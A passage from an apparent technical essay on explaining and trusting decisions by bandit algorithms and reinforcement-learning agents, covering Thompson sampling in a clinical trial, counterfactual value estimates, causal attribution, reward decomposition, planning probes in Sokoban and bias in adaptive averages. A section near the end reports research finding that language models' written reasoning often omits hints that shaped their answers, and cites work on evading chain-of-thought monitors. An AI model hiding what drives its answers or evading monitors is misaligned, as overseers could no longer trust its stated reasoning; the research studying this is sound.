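The score still doesn't show why a lack of data should count in an arm's favour. The designers added the bonus for such arms so that the bandit would make better choices later.

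A bandit can also be interpretable through what it has learned about its arms. In *TapOut* (2025), a UCB1 bandit chooses among strategies for speculative decoding, where a small language model drafts text for a larger one to check. The case for calling the bandit interpretable is that its learned values match the strategies' measured performance. On one benchmark, the best strategy's value was about 0.2 higher than the others. On another, the values differed by only 0.025 on average, and the bandit kept exploring. These values can show an operator which strategies work well, but explaining a particular choice also requires UCB1's exploration bonuses.

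### Two patients with the same record

Random choices are harder to explain when they affect people. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2.2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (Norwood, Yau et al., 2025) describes a breast-cancer trial that uses Thompson sampling to set the odds of each treatment. The trial randomly assigns each patient an experimental drug, then randomly assigns a second treatment to those who don't go on to surgery. The odds depend on the tumour's subtype and on results from earlier patients. Because the assignment is random, two patients with the same subtype who join at the same time can receive different drugs.

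Suppose a trial has the data from the two-arm example. Ana and Beth join on the same day with identical records, and no new results arrive between their assignments. Ana's draws are 0.75 for treatment A and 0.58 for treatment B, so she receives A. Beth's draws are 0.62 for A and 0.71 for B, so she receives B.

Their doctor could give both women the same explanation. Treatment A had worked for 7 of 10 patients and treatment B for 1 of 2. The algorithm calculated a 72.5% probability that A was the better treatment and a 27.5% probability that B was, and it used those probabilities to choose each woman's treatment at random.

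Beth might then ask why she received B when Ana received A. The data and the rule were the same for both women, so only their draws explain the difference. But telling Beth that "B's draw was highest" would mislead her if she took it to mean that B looked better for her. Although B's draw was 0.71, the algorithm estimated B's success rate at 0.5 and A's at 0.667. The draws contained no information about Beth, and if the two women had swapped draws, they would have swapped treatments.

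The draw is therefore a cause of Beth's treatment, since a different draw could have led to a different treatment. It is part of the rationale if "rationale" means what actually produced the choice. But it is not a reason in favour of B, because it doesn't show that B is the better treatment. There are reasons for using a lottery with these odds, since the trial needs more data on B and the evidence so far favours A. Those reasons don't explain why B should go to Beth rather than to Ana.

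The draw comes from the posterior, so the evidence determines how likely each value is. But someone who already knows the posterior learns nothing more about which treatment works from seeing the value drawn. An auditor who also knows the random seed can predict the draw exactly and still have no medical reason to give B to Beth.

The method in the I-SPY2.2 trial shows that the highest draw is partly a detail of programming. It first calculates ρ, the posterior probability that a treatment belongs to the best sequence of treatments. It then makes the chance of assigning that treatment proportional to

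ρ^ψ,

where ψ is a damping constant between 0 and 1. With ψ at 1, treatment B in the example would have a 27.5% chance, as before. With ψ at 0.5 it would have 38.1%, and with ψ at 0 it would have 50%. Norwood and colleagues suggest that an intermediate value may be more practical, because aggressive adaptation can push probabilities close to 0 or 1 and limit exploration.

When ψ is 1, Beth's odds are the same as under ordinary Thompson sampling, but the program can assign her treatment with a single random number. The explanation "B's draw was highest" would then be false, because the program wouldn't compare a draw for each treatment, even though nothing that matters to Beth would have changed. The odds are a better basis for an explanation because they don't depend on how the program carries out the lottery. In the real trial, a patient who asked about her first drug would also need to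 know that the odds depend on how well whole sequences of treatment seem to work.

UCB1 would give both women the same treatment, B. The doctor could explain to each that only two patients in the trial had received B. But this reason concerns what the trial would learn and how later patients might benefit. It doesn't show that B was the better choice for Ana or Beth, and A had the higher observed success rate.

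### CODE and exploration for learning

*Efficient and Interpretable Bandit Algorithms* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Kveton, 2023) calls a bandit algorithm interpretable if it explores in order to reduce uncertainty about the rewards of its arms. This definition is meant for cases such as clinical trials, where researchers need accurate estimates for all the best treatments, not just the winner, to decide which should go on to the next phase.

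Their algorithm, CODE, first discards any arm whose upper confidence bound is lower than another arm's lower confidence bound. It then picks the arm it has tried least among the remaining, "plausible" ones. The bounds are the observed success rate plus or minus

√(2 ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of tries and δ is a small permitted probability of error. With δ at 0.05, the range is 0.7 ± 0.77 for arm A and 0.5 ± 1.73 for arm B. These overlap, so both arms are plausible and CODE chooses B. A complete explanation would be that B could still be the better arm and that CODE has tried it less often.

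This clarity can require many tries of the worse arm. If the observed rates stayed at 70% for A and 50% for B, CODE would try both arms about equally often until their ranges separated, after about 600 tries of each. Those 600 tries of B would produce about 120 fewer successes than the same number of tries of A. Bounds designed for rewards of 0 or 1 would be half as wide, so the ranges would separate after about 150 tries of each arm.

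Mukherjee and colleagues measure interpretability by taking the largest squared error among the estimates for plausible arms at each step and summing these errors over the run. Like regret, this measure requires the true success rates. In five simulated experiments, three of them built from data on films, wine and heart failure, CODE had the lowest total error and regret similar to that of a UCB method. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in all five, but they class both Thompson sampling and UCB as uninterpretable. They argue that Thompson sampling's estimates for arms it rarely chooses remain highly uncertain.

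This is an unusual meaning of "interpretable". UCB1 fails the test even though its choices have simple explanations, while an algorithm passes if it explores for the first 500 of 10,000 rounds and is greedy after that. The test measures how much people could learn about the arms from the algorithm's data, which is useful to the designers of the next trial but wouldn't help Beth understand her treatment.

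### Value gain

People who run a bandit often need to know whether each part of it is worth keeping. In *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits*, Maher, Gobbo and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard for such operators, assuming they have no statistical training. All six authors work at Metica, a London company, and the dashboard is in commercial use, so they are evaluating their own product.

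The dashboard's main measure, value gain, is the average reward from the current policy minus the average reward from the same policy without some component. The component might be an arm or a feature of the context. Running both versions would give some users a potentially worse service, so Maher and colleagues estimate the second average from existing records. Their example of an estimator uses inverse propensity scores:

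v(π̄) ≈ (1/n) Σ [π̄(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

Here π is the current policy and π̄ is the policy without the component. For visitor i, xᵢ is the context, aᵢ is the arm the visitor saw and rᵢ is the reward. The fraction compares how likely each policy is to show that arm to that visitor, so a result counts for more if π̄ is more likely than π to show the arm, and for nothing if π̄ would never show it.

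Suppose a shop's bandit shows a new home page to 80% of visitors at random and the old page to the rest. The shop wants to know what it gains from the new page.

| Page | Visitors | Purchases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 800 | 96 | 0/0.8 = 0 |
| Old | 200 | 16 | 1/0.2 = 5 |

The current policy yields 112 purchases from 1,000 visitors, or 0.112 per visitor. Without the new page, everyone would see the old one, and the estimated rate would be (5 × 16)/1,000 = 0.08 purchases per visitor. The value gain is therefore 0.032, or about three extra purchases per 100 visitors. Its standard error is about 0.019, so 1,000 visitors would not be enough to rule out a gain of zero.

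The calculation depends on the selection probabilities that the step 228 snapshot leaves out, and it becomes unstable when they are small. If the bandit showed the old page to only 1% of visitors, each purchase there would have a weight of 100. A single extra purchase among 1,000 visitors would raise the estimate by 0.1, more than the whole estimate in the example. If the bandit never showed the old page, there would be no records to reweight. This is a common problem with UCB rules, which give every arm but one a probability of 0 at each step. Although their choices are easier to explain than those of Thompson sampling, this makes their records less suited to this estimator. Other estimators can fill the gap with a model's predictions, but the answer then depends on the model.

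The dashboard also reports each arm's value gain, labeled "expected benefit". In the prototype, a mobile game offers purchases at different prices, and the $0.99 offer has an expected benefit of 0.17, meaning the bandit earns 17 cents more per player than it would without that offer. If the offer were removed, players who now see it would see a different one, so the figure depends on the alternatives. For example, if two offers each earn $1.00 per player and a third earns $0.60, removing either of the better two would lose nothing, because the other can replace it. Both therefore have an expected benefit of 0, but removing both would lose 40 cents per player.

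Maher and colleagues tested the dashboard in three 45-minute interviews with marketing professionals who would use such a system in their daily work. All three had extensive experience with A/B tests, which compare fixed alternatives, but little with contextual bandits. They quickly understood the overall improvement over the original offer and relied on that figure alone when they said they would keep the bandit running. They could also identify the better and worse offers.

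None of the three interviewees could define expected benefit, even after extensive prompting. They knew it compared an offer with something, but not with what. Each first suggested the original offer, then realised this couldn't be right because the original offer had a benefit of its own. Maher and colleagues accept that the heading was a mistake, since it made sense to them as statisticians but not to the interviewees. All three also asked whether the results were statistically significant, and two wanted to know how many observations lay behind each figure.

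Maher and colleagues conclude that careful design can let non-experts manage such systems, and they encourage other designers to use technical measures. They point out that no interviewee objected to the estimation methods behind the dashboard. But the interviewees used expected benefit to help rank the offers though they could not define it, so their acceptance of the figures is weak evidence that they understood them.

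## Why a reinforcement-learning agent took this action

A bandit's choice follows from a few counts, a rule and sometimes a random draw, so a log can hold the complete explanation. A reinforcement-learning agent's policy is often a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters. A full record of how it computed one action would tell a person almost nothing, so a usable explanation has to be selective. The question "Why did the delivery robot go to the charger?" has at least four kinds of answer:

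- Input: its battery reading was low.
- Alternative: charging had a higher expected return than delivering the parcel at once.
- Outcome: it would be able to deliver a full load later.
- Training: trips to the charger had paid off in earlier runs.

All four explanations can be true of the same action. Each can also sound right when it is false, because anyone who knows what a low battery means would guess the reason without examining the robot. An explanation is plausible if it fits what the listener expects and faithful if it matches what produced the decision. Testing whether it is faithful requires changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the action changes.

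### Causal responsibility

Inputs are the easiest causes to change. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) score them by responsibility, a measure from the philosophy and mathematics of causation. An input is a cause of an action if changing it along with some set of other inputs produces a different action, but changing only those other inputs does not. The set can be empty. If k other inputs had to change, the input's responsibility is 1/(1 + k).

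Suppose the robot goes to the charger if its battery is low or if a cold-weather warning is in force, and today both are true. Raising the battery reading or cancelling the warning alone makes no difference, because the other condition still sends the robot to the charger. A method that changed one input at a time would therefore find no cause. Changing both makes the robot deliver the parcel, so the reading and the warning each have a responsibility of 1/2. On a day with a low battery but no warning, raising the reading alone would change the robot's action, so the reading would have a responsibility of 1.

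Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, MeanRESP, automates this test:

1. Pick an input, or a group of inputs, to test.
2. Change none of the other inputs, then one, then two and so on, keeping only changes that leave the action the same.
3. In each case, give the tested input new values, rerun the policy and count how often the action changes.
4. Turn the count into a share of all trials, and divide it by 1 plus the number of other inputs changed.

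The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, so a faster version samples them. Without the division by 1 + k, the sampled score would estimate a Shapley value.

The algorithm reruns the policy on altered inputs, so a positive score means that the policy's action actually changed. However, some of these inputs may describe situations that never occur, and the ranking depends on which definition of a cause the analyst uses. On a simulated taxi task, scores based on two published definitions correlated at only 0.39 with each other, although one of them correlated at 0.71 with Shapley values.

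Nashed and colleagues designed the method mainly for planners, which compute a policy from an explicit model of the environment. For a planner, it can also test whether a reward, a transition probability or the value of a later state caused the choice. A trained network usually has no separate record of these, so the method can test only its inputs. For agents without an explicit model, *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a graph of causal links between readable quantities. Experts must first choose the quantities, and CausalXRL has trouble with hundreds of variables.

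Nashed and colleagues also ran two user studies with about 200 people each, recruited online. Participants watched clips of a simulated car on a highway. In the first study, they ranked seven explanations of each clip by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Three came from older methods based on rules of thumb. For each type of information (the current situation, rewards and transition probabilities), participants preferred the causal explanation to the older one. The type of information also mattered, as an older method's explanation of the current situation ranked above the causal explanations of rewards and transition probabilities.

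In the second study, some participants imagined being passengers and the rest imagined being drivers who could take over. They rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The role made a statistically significant difference only for explanations that referred to later states. Ratings of trust and understanding correlated at 0.68.

Neither study tested whether the explanations were true. Every sentence had the form "The car did this because of that", even when the method behind it was not presented as identifying causes. Participants saw only the clip and the sentence, so they could judge whether the reason fitted the scene but not whether it had affected the policy. A sentence about a nearby truck might have ranked well even if the truck had no effect on the policy. The rankings are therefore evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness,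 which is tested by rerunning the policy.

### Reward decomposition

Someone who asks why the robot went to charge may want to know why it didn't deliver the parcel first. The short answer is that the agent estimated a value of 4.05 for charging and 2 for delivering, but a single total can hide a trade-off. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) proposed splitting the reward into meaningful parts and learning a separate value for each.

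Suppose the robot also receives a penalty of 1 for each step that the parcel on board stays undelivered. Delivering now incurs no penalty. A trip to the charger incurs the penalty on the first two steps, whether or not the charger is available, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

| | Delivery rewards | Lateness fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 4.05 | −1.90 | 2.15 |
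| Deliver now | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Difference | +2.05 | −1.90 | +0.15 |

The two actions seem nearly equivalent from their totals, but the components show that the robot's large expected gain in deliveries is almost canceled by an expected loss in fees.

The agent learns both components from the same experience. After each step, it moves each component's estimate towards that component's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next action. The next action must be the one with the highest total. If the agent instead used the best next action for each component separately, the delivery estimate would be based on a trip to the charger and the lateness estimate on an immediate delivery. Their sum would be 4.05 + 0 = 4.05, a return that no policy can achieve.

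A developer can test the explanation by multiplying the stored lateness estimates by 1.1. This raises the fees for charging to 2.09 and lowers the total to 1.96, so the robot should deliver now. If it still goes to the charger, it is not acting on these components. This could happen if the developer had fitted the components as a second model after the agent was trained, because such a model can reproduce the agent's totals without affecting its choices.

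A decomposition can faithfully describe the agent's reasons even when the estimates behind them are wrong. If the charger has been out of order since yesterday, the robot's estimates will still show a gain of 2.05 from going there, and it will go because of that mistaken estimate. The decomposition also doesn't show which events the agent expects. A delivery value of 4.05 could mean either a certain 4.05 or an even chance of 8.1 and nothing.

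### Intended outcomes

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that value estimates cannot in general reveal the future an agent expects. Suppose a robot leaves its depot and reaches a fork, where it can take a bridge or a tunnel to the customer. Both routes take the same number of steps, and the delivery earns a reward of 10 on the third step. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the depot is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 by either route. Two robots that break this tie differently can therefore have identical value tables, even though one always takes the bridge and the other always takes the tunnel.

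Yau and colleagues conclude that the agent must record its expectations during training. Their method adds a "belief map", which stores the expected number of future visits to each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Each time the agent updates a value, it makes a matching update to the map:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a′) − H(s,a)].

H(s,a) is the whole map for taking action a in state s, and α is the learning rate. The term 1(s,a) adds one visit to the current state-action pair, and H(s′,a′) is the map for the best action in the next state. After training converges, the maps for leaving the depot differ as follows.

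| Expected visits | Robot that takes the bridge | Robot that takes the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the depot | 1 | 1 |
| Take the bridge | 0.9 | 0 |
| Take the tunnel | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deliver after the bridge | 0.81 | 0 |
| Deliver after the tunnel | 0 | 0.81 |
| Value of leaving | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Multiplying each entry in the map by its reward and adding the results gives the value. Yau and colleagues prove that this equality holds at every stage of training if the agent uses tables and both the values and the map start at zero. They also used it to check their code. The equality is a weak test of faithfulness, though, because swapping the two robots' maps in the table would give each robot a false explanation that still adds up to the correct value. The explanation is trustworthy because the same updates produced the map and the values.

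The guarantee does not extend to deep Q-learning, which estimates values with a neural network, because the network starts from random numbers. Yau and colleagues still obtained informative maps from such agents, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute a false intention to an agent and hold the wrong party accountable.

Their general claim, that no method applied after training can recover such explanations, goes further than their example supports. It rules out only methods that see nothing but the values. An observer who can run the robot can see which road it takes, and other numbers inside a network may hold information that its value estimates lack. *Interpretable by Design* (2025) argues more cautiously that methods applied after training try to extract information from networks that nobody designed to provide it.

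Running an agent may not explain its actions because, as Yau and colleagues point out, its expectations may differ from what happens. In blackjack, they compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. The weaker agent's map showed that it more strongly expected to go over 21 if it took another card, which explained why it stopped early. A simulation would have shown its cautious play but not this mistaken expectation.

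A belief map can include side effects that the agent expects but doesn't intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. If delivering the parcel now also guaranteed the later full load, the robot would have no reason to go to the charger first, so the full load is intended. Guaranteeing that the parcel would arrive late wouldn't make immediate delivery any better for the robot, so the delay is a side effect.

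### Attribution to training experience

Arithmetic is enough to work out how a past result affects a bandit's current choice. Tracing that effect is harder when the policy is a neural network, because each result slightly changes many parameters at once, and the changed policy then collects different data.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second problem by analyzing one round of training at a time. It studies PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of records with the current policy and updating the policy on that batch. To find the records behind an action, the method compares the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the action more likely with the direction in which a given record pushes them. The record's score is the dot product of the two, summed over the updates that used the record.

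Suppose a policy has two parameters. The logarithm of the action's probability rises at a rate of 3 per unit increase in the first parameter and 1 per unit increase in the second. If a record moves the parameters in the direction (2, −1), its score is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the record raises the logarithm by about 0.05, which makes the action about 5% more likely. A record that moves the parameters in the direction (−1, 2) has a score of −1 and makes the action about 1% less likely.

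Hu and colleagues used these scores to trace how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed better than average, or another action had seemed worse, almost regardless of the situation. Saying that the car slowed down at this stage because it had learned not to tailgate would therefore be plausible but misleading. Later, the most influential records came mostly from situations in which the car was close behind another. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and noise dominated them.

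To check the scores, Hu and colleagues removed the records that seemed to reduce return and repeated the round from the same starting policy. The retrained policies generally achieved higher returns. Many of the removed records had wrong estimates of whether an action was better than average, so training on them had pushed the agent toward worse actions. This experiment supports the scores for return, but it doesn't test whether the records credited with a particular action caused the agent to take it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because removing a record would also change the data collected in later rounds.

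*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces a record's influence over several rounds. In a simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful in the short term were beneficial later. Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with what happened when they removed groups of records and retrained over two rounds, with the new policy collecting its own data. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated walking and running tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a method that ignored later rounds, they were 0.06 and 0.14.

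Correlations this low make the scores poor evidence that a particular experience led to a particular result, but the scores can still improve training. When Liu and colleagues used them to discard harmful records, agents needed on average 42.8% less new data to match standard training. Filtering only requires removing records that are harmful on average, which is less demanding than identifying the specific records that led to one action.

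### Testing for plans in Sokoban

Agents that play Sokoban allow an unusually thorough test of an explanation. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The DRC agent plays well and improves when it gets extra time before its first move. Planning is a natural explanation, but DRC is model-free, meaning that nobody gave it an explicit model for predicting the results of its moves. It might instead have learned many good habits.

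*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) begins by defining planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

Bush and colleagues then looked for plans in the network's internal state. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from these numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had time to compute before acting.

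A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the agent's internal state and watched how it moved. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the required direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tested random patterns of similar size.

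| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns matter because any disturbance might push the agent off its usual route, and these patterns did quite often. The probe patterns worked much better, especially in the third layer. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its internal routes. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes from examples in which the agent seemed to abandon a blocked route or match boxes to different targets.

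*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap by examining how a DRC network builds its routes. It found that individual channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, directly represent future moves in one direction. Erasing what 59 of these "path channels" had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels erased.

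The network's weights extend these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it. To test a further prediction of this account, Taufeeque and colleagues made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The agent then solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

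The Sokoban results also show the limits of Yau and colleagues' argument. The researchers recovered an agent's expected future after training, without a belief map, by using its internal state instead of its value estimates. This depended on a convenient feature of the game, that each square of the board corresponds to a place in the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four other networks trained on the same game, but 21 channels in the main network had no clear meaning. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

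### Language-model agents that state their reasons

Many agents are now language models trained further by reinforcement learning. Unlike other agents, they often write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not fully explain the action. It is also output from the network, and if training rewards only the final result, the reward does not directly require the reasoning to mention everything that affected the choice.

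In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably changed its choice. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rate at first, but it then levelled off well below 100%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

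The main reply is that these hints were too easy. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when hints were harder and a model had to reason through several steps to use them, its written reasoning almost always showed that it had done so. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, similarly distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that merely accompanies it.

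The two sets of results are compatible. Written reasoning is good evidence about a long calculation that the model could not do without writing out the steps, but poor evidence that no simple cue influenced the answer. An item's position in a list is one such cue. An agent biased towards the first item could discuss price and quality sensibly without mentioning that bias.

Researchers can also compare the written reasoning with the model's internal state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a decoder to read an agent's planned route from its internal activity, both before and after the agent reasons. The decoder predicts all the steps at once, because a decoder that predicted them one by one could work out a sensible route itself instead of reading the agent's. As in Sokoban, finding a plan in the model is not enough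 to show that the model uses it, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) requires separate evidence for what information is present and what information is used. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) applies the same distinction to value. It alters the internal signals related to how good each option is and examines how those signals relate to the agent's decisions in navigation and online shopping.

Operators without access to a model's internal state can test a stated reason by changing the situation. Suppose a shopping agent writes that it chose a kettle because it was the cheapest. The operator can raise the kettle's price above the others and run the agent again, several times in case its choices vary by chance. If the agent still chooses the kettle at the higher price, but stops choosing it when it moves from the top of the list to the bottom, the choice depended on the kettle's position rather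 than its price.

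## What it means for a decision to be reliable

An operator who asks whether she can rely on an advertising bandit might mean at least five different things.

| Sense | Claim about the bandit | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one choice | The advertisement it just chose is probably the best one | Calculate that probability from the data so far |
| Calibration | Its stated uncertainty is right, so its 90% ranges contain the true click rate 90% of the time | Compare many stated ranges with known click rates, usually in simulation |
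| Repeatability | A second run from scratch would reach much the same result | Repeat the whole run with new random seeds |
| Performance bound | Its total regret will stay below a stated limit | Prove the limit, or measure regret in many simulated runs |
| Robustness | It will still perform well if visitors' behaviour changes | Change the conditions and measure again |

Under Thompson sampling, confidence in a choice equals the probability of selecting it, so confidence was only 27.5% when the algorithm chose arm B in the two-arm example. The algorithm has to make some low-confidence choices like this to learn, so they are not a sign that it is faulty.

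### Having one kind of reliability without another

The bandit that fails to record one click in ten is confident and repeatable but badly calibrated. After it has shown the better advertisement 10,000 times, its 95% range for the click rate is about 62% to 64%, but the true rate is 70%.

Good performance doesn't guarantee repeatability either. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, analysed Thompson sampling with two arms that succeed on every try. Regret is always zero, so no performance bound could be better. After n₁ tries of arm 1 and n₂ tries of arm 2, the posteriors are Beta(n₁ + 1, 1) and Beta(n₂ + 1, 1), and the selection probability of arm 1 is

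(n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2).

The first choice is equally likely to be either arm. The chosen arm then has a 2/3 probability of being chosen again, so after two steps the splits 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2 each have a probability of 1/3. Likewise, after 100 steps every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely. After a run that ended 90–10, the algorithm would assign an 89% probability to arm 1 being better. After another run, it could assign the same probability to arm 2 being better, although the arms are identical.

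If both arms always fail, the effect reverses. The arm with more tries becomes less likely to be chosen, and the split approaches even. Under UCB1, the split approaches even whatever success rate the arms share. Kalvit and Zeevi note that the split matters to a platform that assigns jobs to equally good workers, who would expect similar amounts of work. Under Thompson sampling, one worker could get nearly all of it.

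### The belief band in TS-Insight

In TS-Insight, the reliability question is when a choice was "outside the certainty region". The dashboard shades a 50% band of each arm's posterior, so by definition half of all draws fall outside it, yet Vares and colleagues write that such a draw "signals a rare event".

The draw behind a choice falls outside even more often, because it is the highest of several. Suppose K arms have identical, symmetric posteriors. The band then runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th. The highest draw is below the upper edge only if all K draws are, which has a probability of 0.75^K. Subtracting the cases in which all K draws are below the lower edge gives the chance that the chosen draw lies inside the band:

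0.75^K − 0.25^K.

| Identical arms | Chosen draw inside the band | Chosen draw outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 59% |
| 5 | 24% | 76% |
| 9 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 94.4% |

The paper-screening system AutoDiscover has nine arms. If their posteriors were identical and symmetric, more than 90% of choices would fall outside the certainty region even when nothing unusual was happening. A wider band would help, but with ten such arms, the chosen draw would still fall outside a 95% band 22% of the time.

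The flag also doesn't measure confidence, because it can appear equally often when the algorithm is nearly certain and when it has no preference. Suppose one arm has 600 successes in 1,000 tries and the other has 400. The algorithm is practically certain to choose the first arm, and that arm's draw falls outside its own band half of the time. With two identical arms, the algorithm is equally likely to choose either, and the chosen arm's draw still falls outside its band half of the time.

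In the two-arm example, B's posterior is Beta(2,2) and its band runs from about 0.33 to 0.67, so the draw of 0.71 lies just outside it. B needs a fairly high draw to beat A, so about 71% of its wins would be flagged for falling outside the band.

Another problem is where the band lies. No value outside a highest-density region should be more likely than a value inside it. Vares and colleagues define the region this way but approximate it with the smallest band centred on the posterior mean that holds half of the probability. The two are the same when the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, but they can differ a lot when it is lopsided.

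Suppose an arm started from the flat prior and has had 18 failures and no successes, which is easy to imagine when few papers are relevant. Its posterior is Beta(1,19), with a mean of 0.05. The curve is highest at 0 and falls from there, so the true 50% region runs from 0 to x, where

1 − (1 − x)¹⁹ = 0.5,

which gives x ≈ 0.036. The band centred on the mean runs from about 0.019 to 0.081. It is nearly twice as wide and leaves out the most likely values. A draw of 0.01 would be flagged and a draw of 0.08 would not, although values near 0.01 are almost four times as likely.

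The error is worst for an idle arm whose prior has faded. At Beta(0.1, 0.1), the true region is two narrow intervals, one near 0 and one near 1. The centred band runs from about 0.001 to 0.999 and covers exactly the half of the probability with the lowest density. A draw of 0.5, the least likely value, would therefore appear typical.

The band's width still shows how much the data have narrowed down an arm's success rate and, in discounted versions, how fast that knowledge fades. Users can also check the sampler against the band. Over 1,000 steps, about 500 of an arm's draws should fall inside its band, with a standard deviation of 16, if the user counts every draw and not only the winning ones. A count of 400 would point to a fault in the sampler or the log.

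### Why a bandit's averages come out too low

After a run, the operator may want to report how good each advertisement was. The obvious estimate is the number of clicks divided by the number of showings. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this average tends to be too low when a bandit collects the data.

Their smallest example has two arms, A and B, and three tries. A greedy algorithm tries each arm once, then gives the third try to the arm with the better result, or to A if they tie. If each arm succeeds half the time, the four possible pairs of first results are equally likely.

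| First result of A | First result of B | Third try | A's average, expected | B's average, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| Success | Failure | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the four cases | | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both averages come out at 0.4375 instead of 0.5. The last case explains A's shortfall. If A always got the third try, its average would be right. But when A fails and B succeeds, A's average stays at 0 instead of rising to 0.25 in expectation. With success rates a and b, this case has a probability of (1 − a)b and costs A's average a/2, so the bias is

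−½a(1 − a)b.

In general, a bandit algorithm tries an arm more often after a lucky start, which pulls the arm's average reward back towards its true value, and less often after an unlucky start, which tends to leave the average too low. Nie and colleagues show that the bias in this average is never positive if the algorithm meets two conditions. A better record for an arm must never make the algorithm less likely to choose it, and the results of an arm that isn't chosen must not affect which of the other arms is chosen. Greedy, ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and a UCB method all meet both conditions.

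An operator who reports only the winning arm's average overestimates its true mean on average, even though the average of any arm named in advance is too low in expectation. In the example, the higher of the two final averages is 0.6875 in expectation, well above the true mean of 0.5.

The bias can be small in long runs. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derived its size for UCB1 and related methods. The bias matters most when several arms tie for best. With two tied arms whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each arm's average reward is, by their formula, about 0.12 standard errors too low after 10,000 steps and still about 0.08 too low after 100 million. More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret.

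The algorithm's posteriors are still valid given its prior. If success rates across many problems are distributed as the prior assumes, a correctly computed 50% range contains the true rate in half of those problems, however the algorithm chose its arms. This calibration is an average over problems, so it doesn't ensure that the ranges are right half of the time for one particular pair of advertisements, which is the standard that most scientific journals and regulators apply to a confidence interval.

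### Confidence intervals for adaptive data

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works if the number of tries is fixed in advance or reliably settles close to a predictable value in long runs. Statisticians call an algorithm with the second property stable, and UCB1 is one example. Thompson sampling is only partly stable, as Han (2026) proved in *Thompson sampling* for a version with bell-shaped posteriors. The number of tries settles for every inferior arm, and for the best arm if there is only one. If several arms tie for best, their shares of the tries remain random however long the run, as with Kalvit and Zeevi's identical arms.

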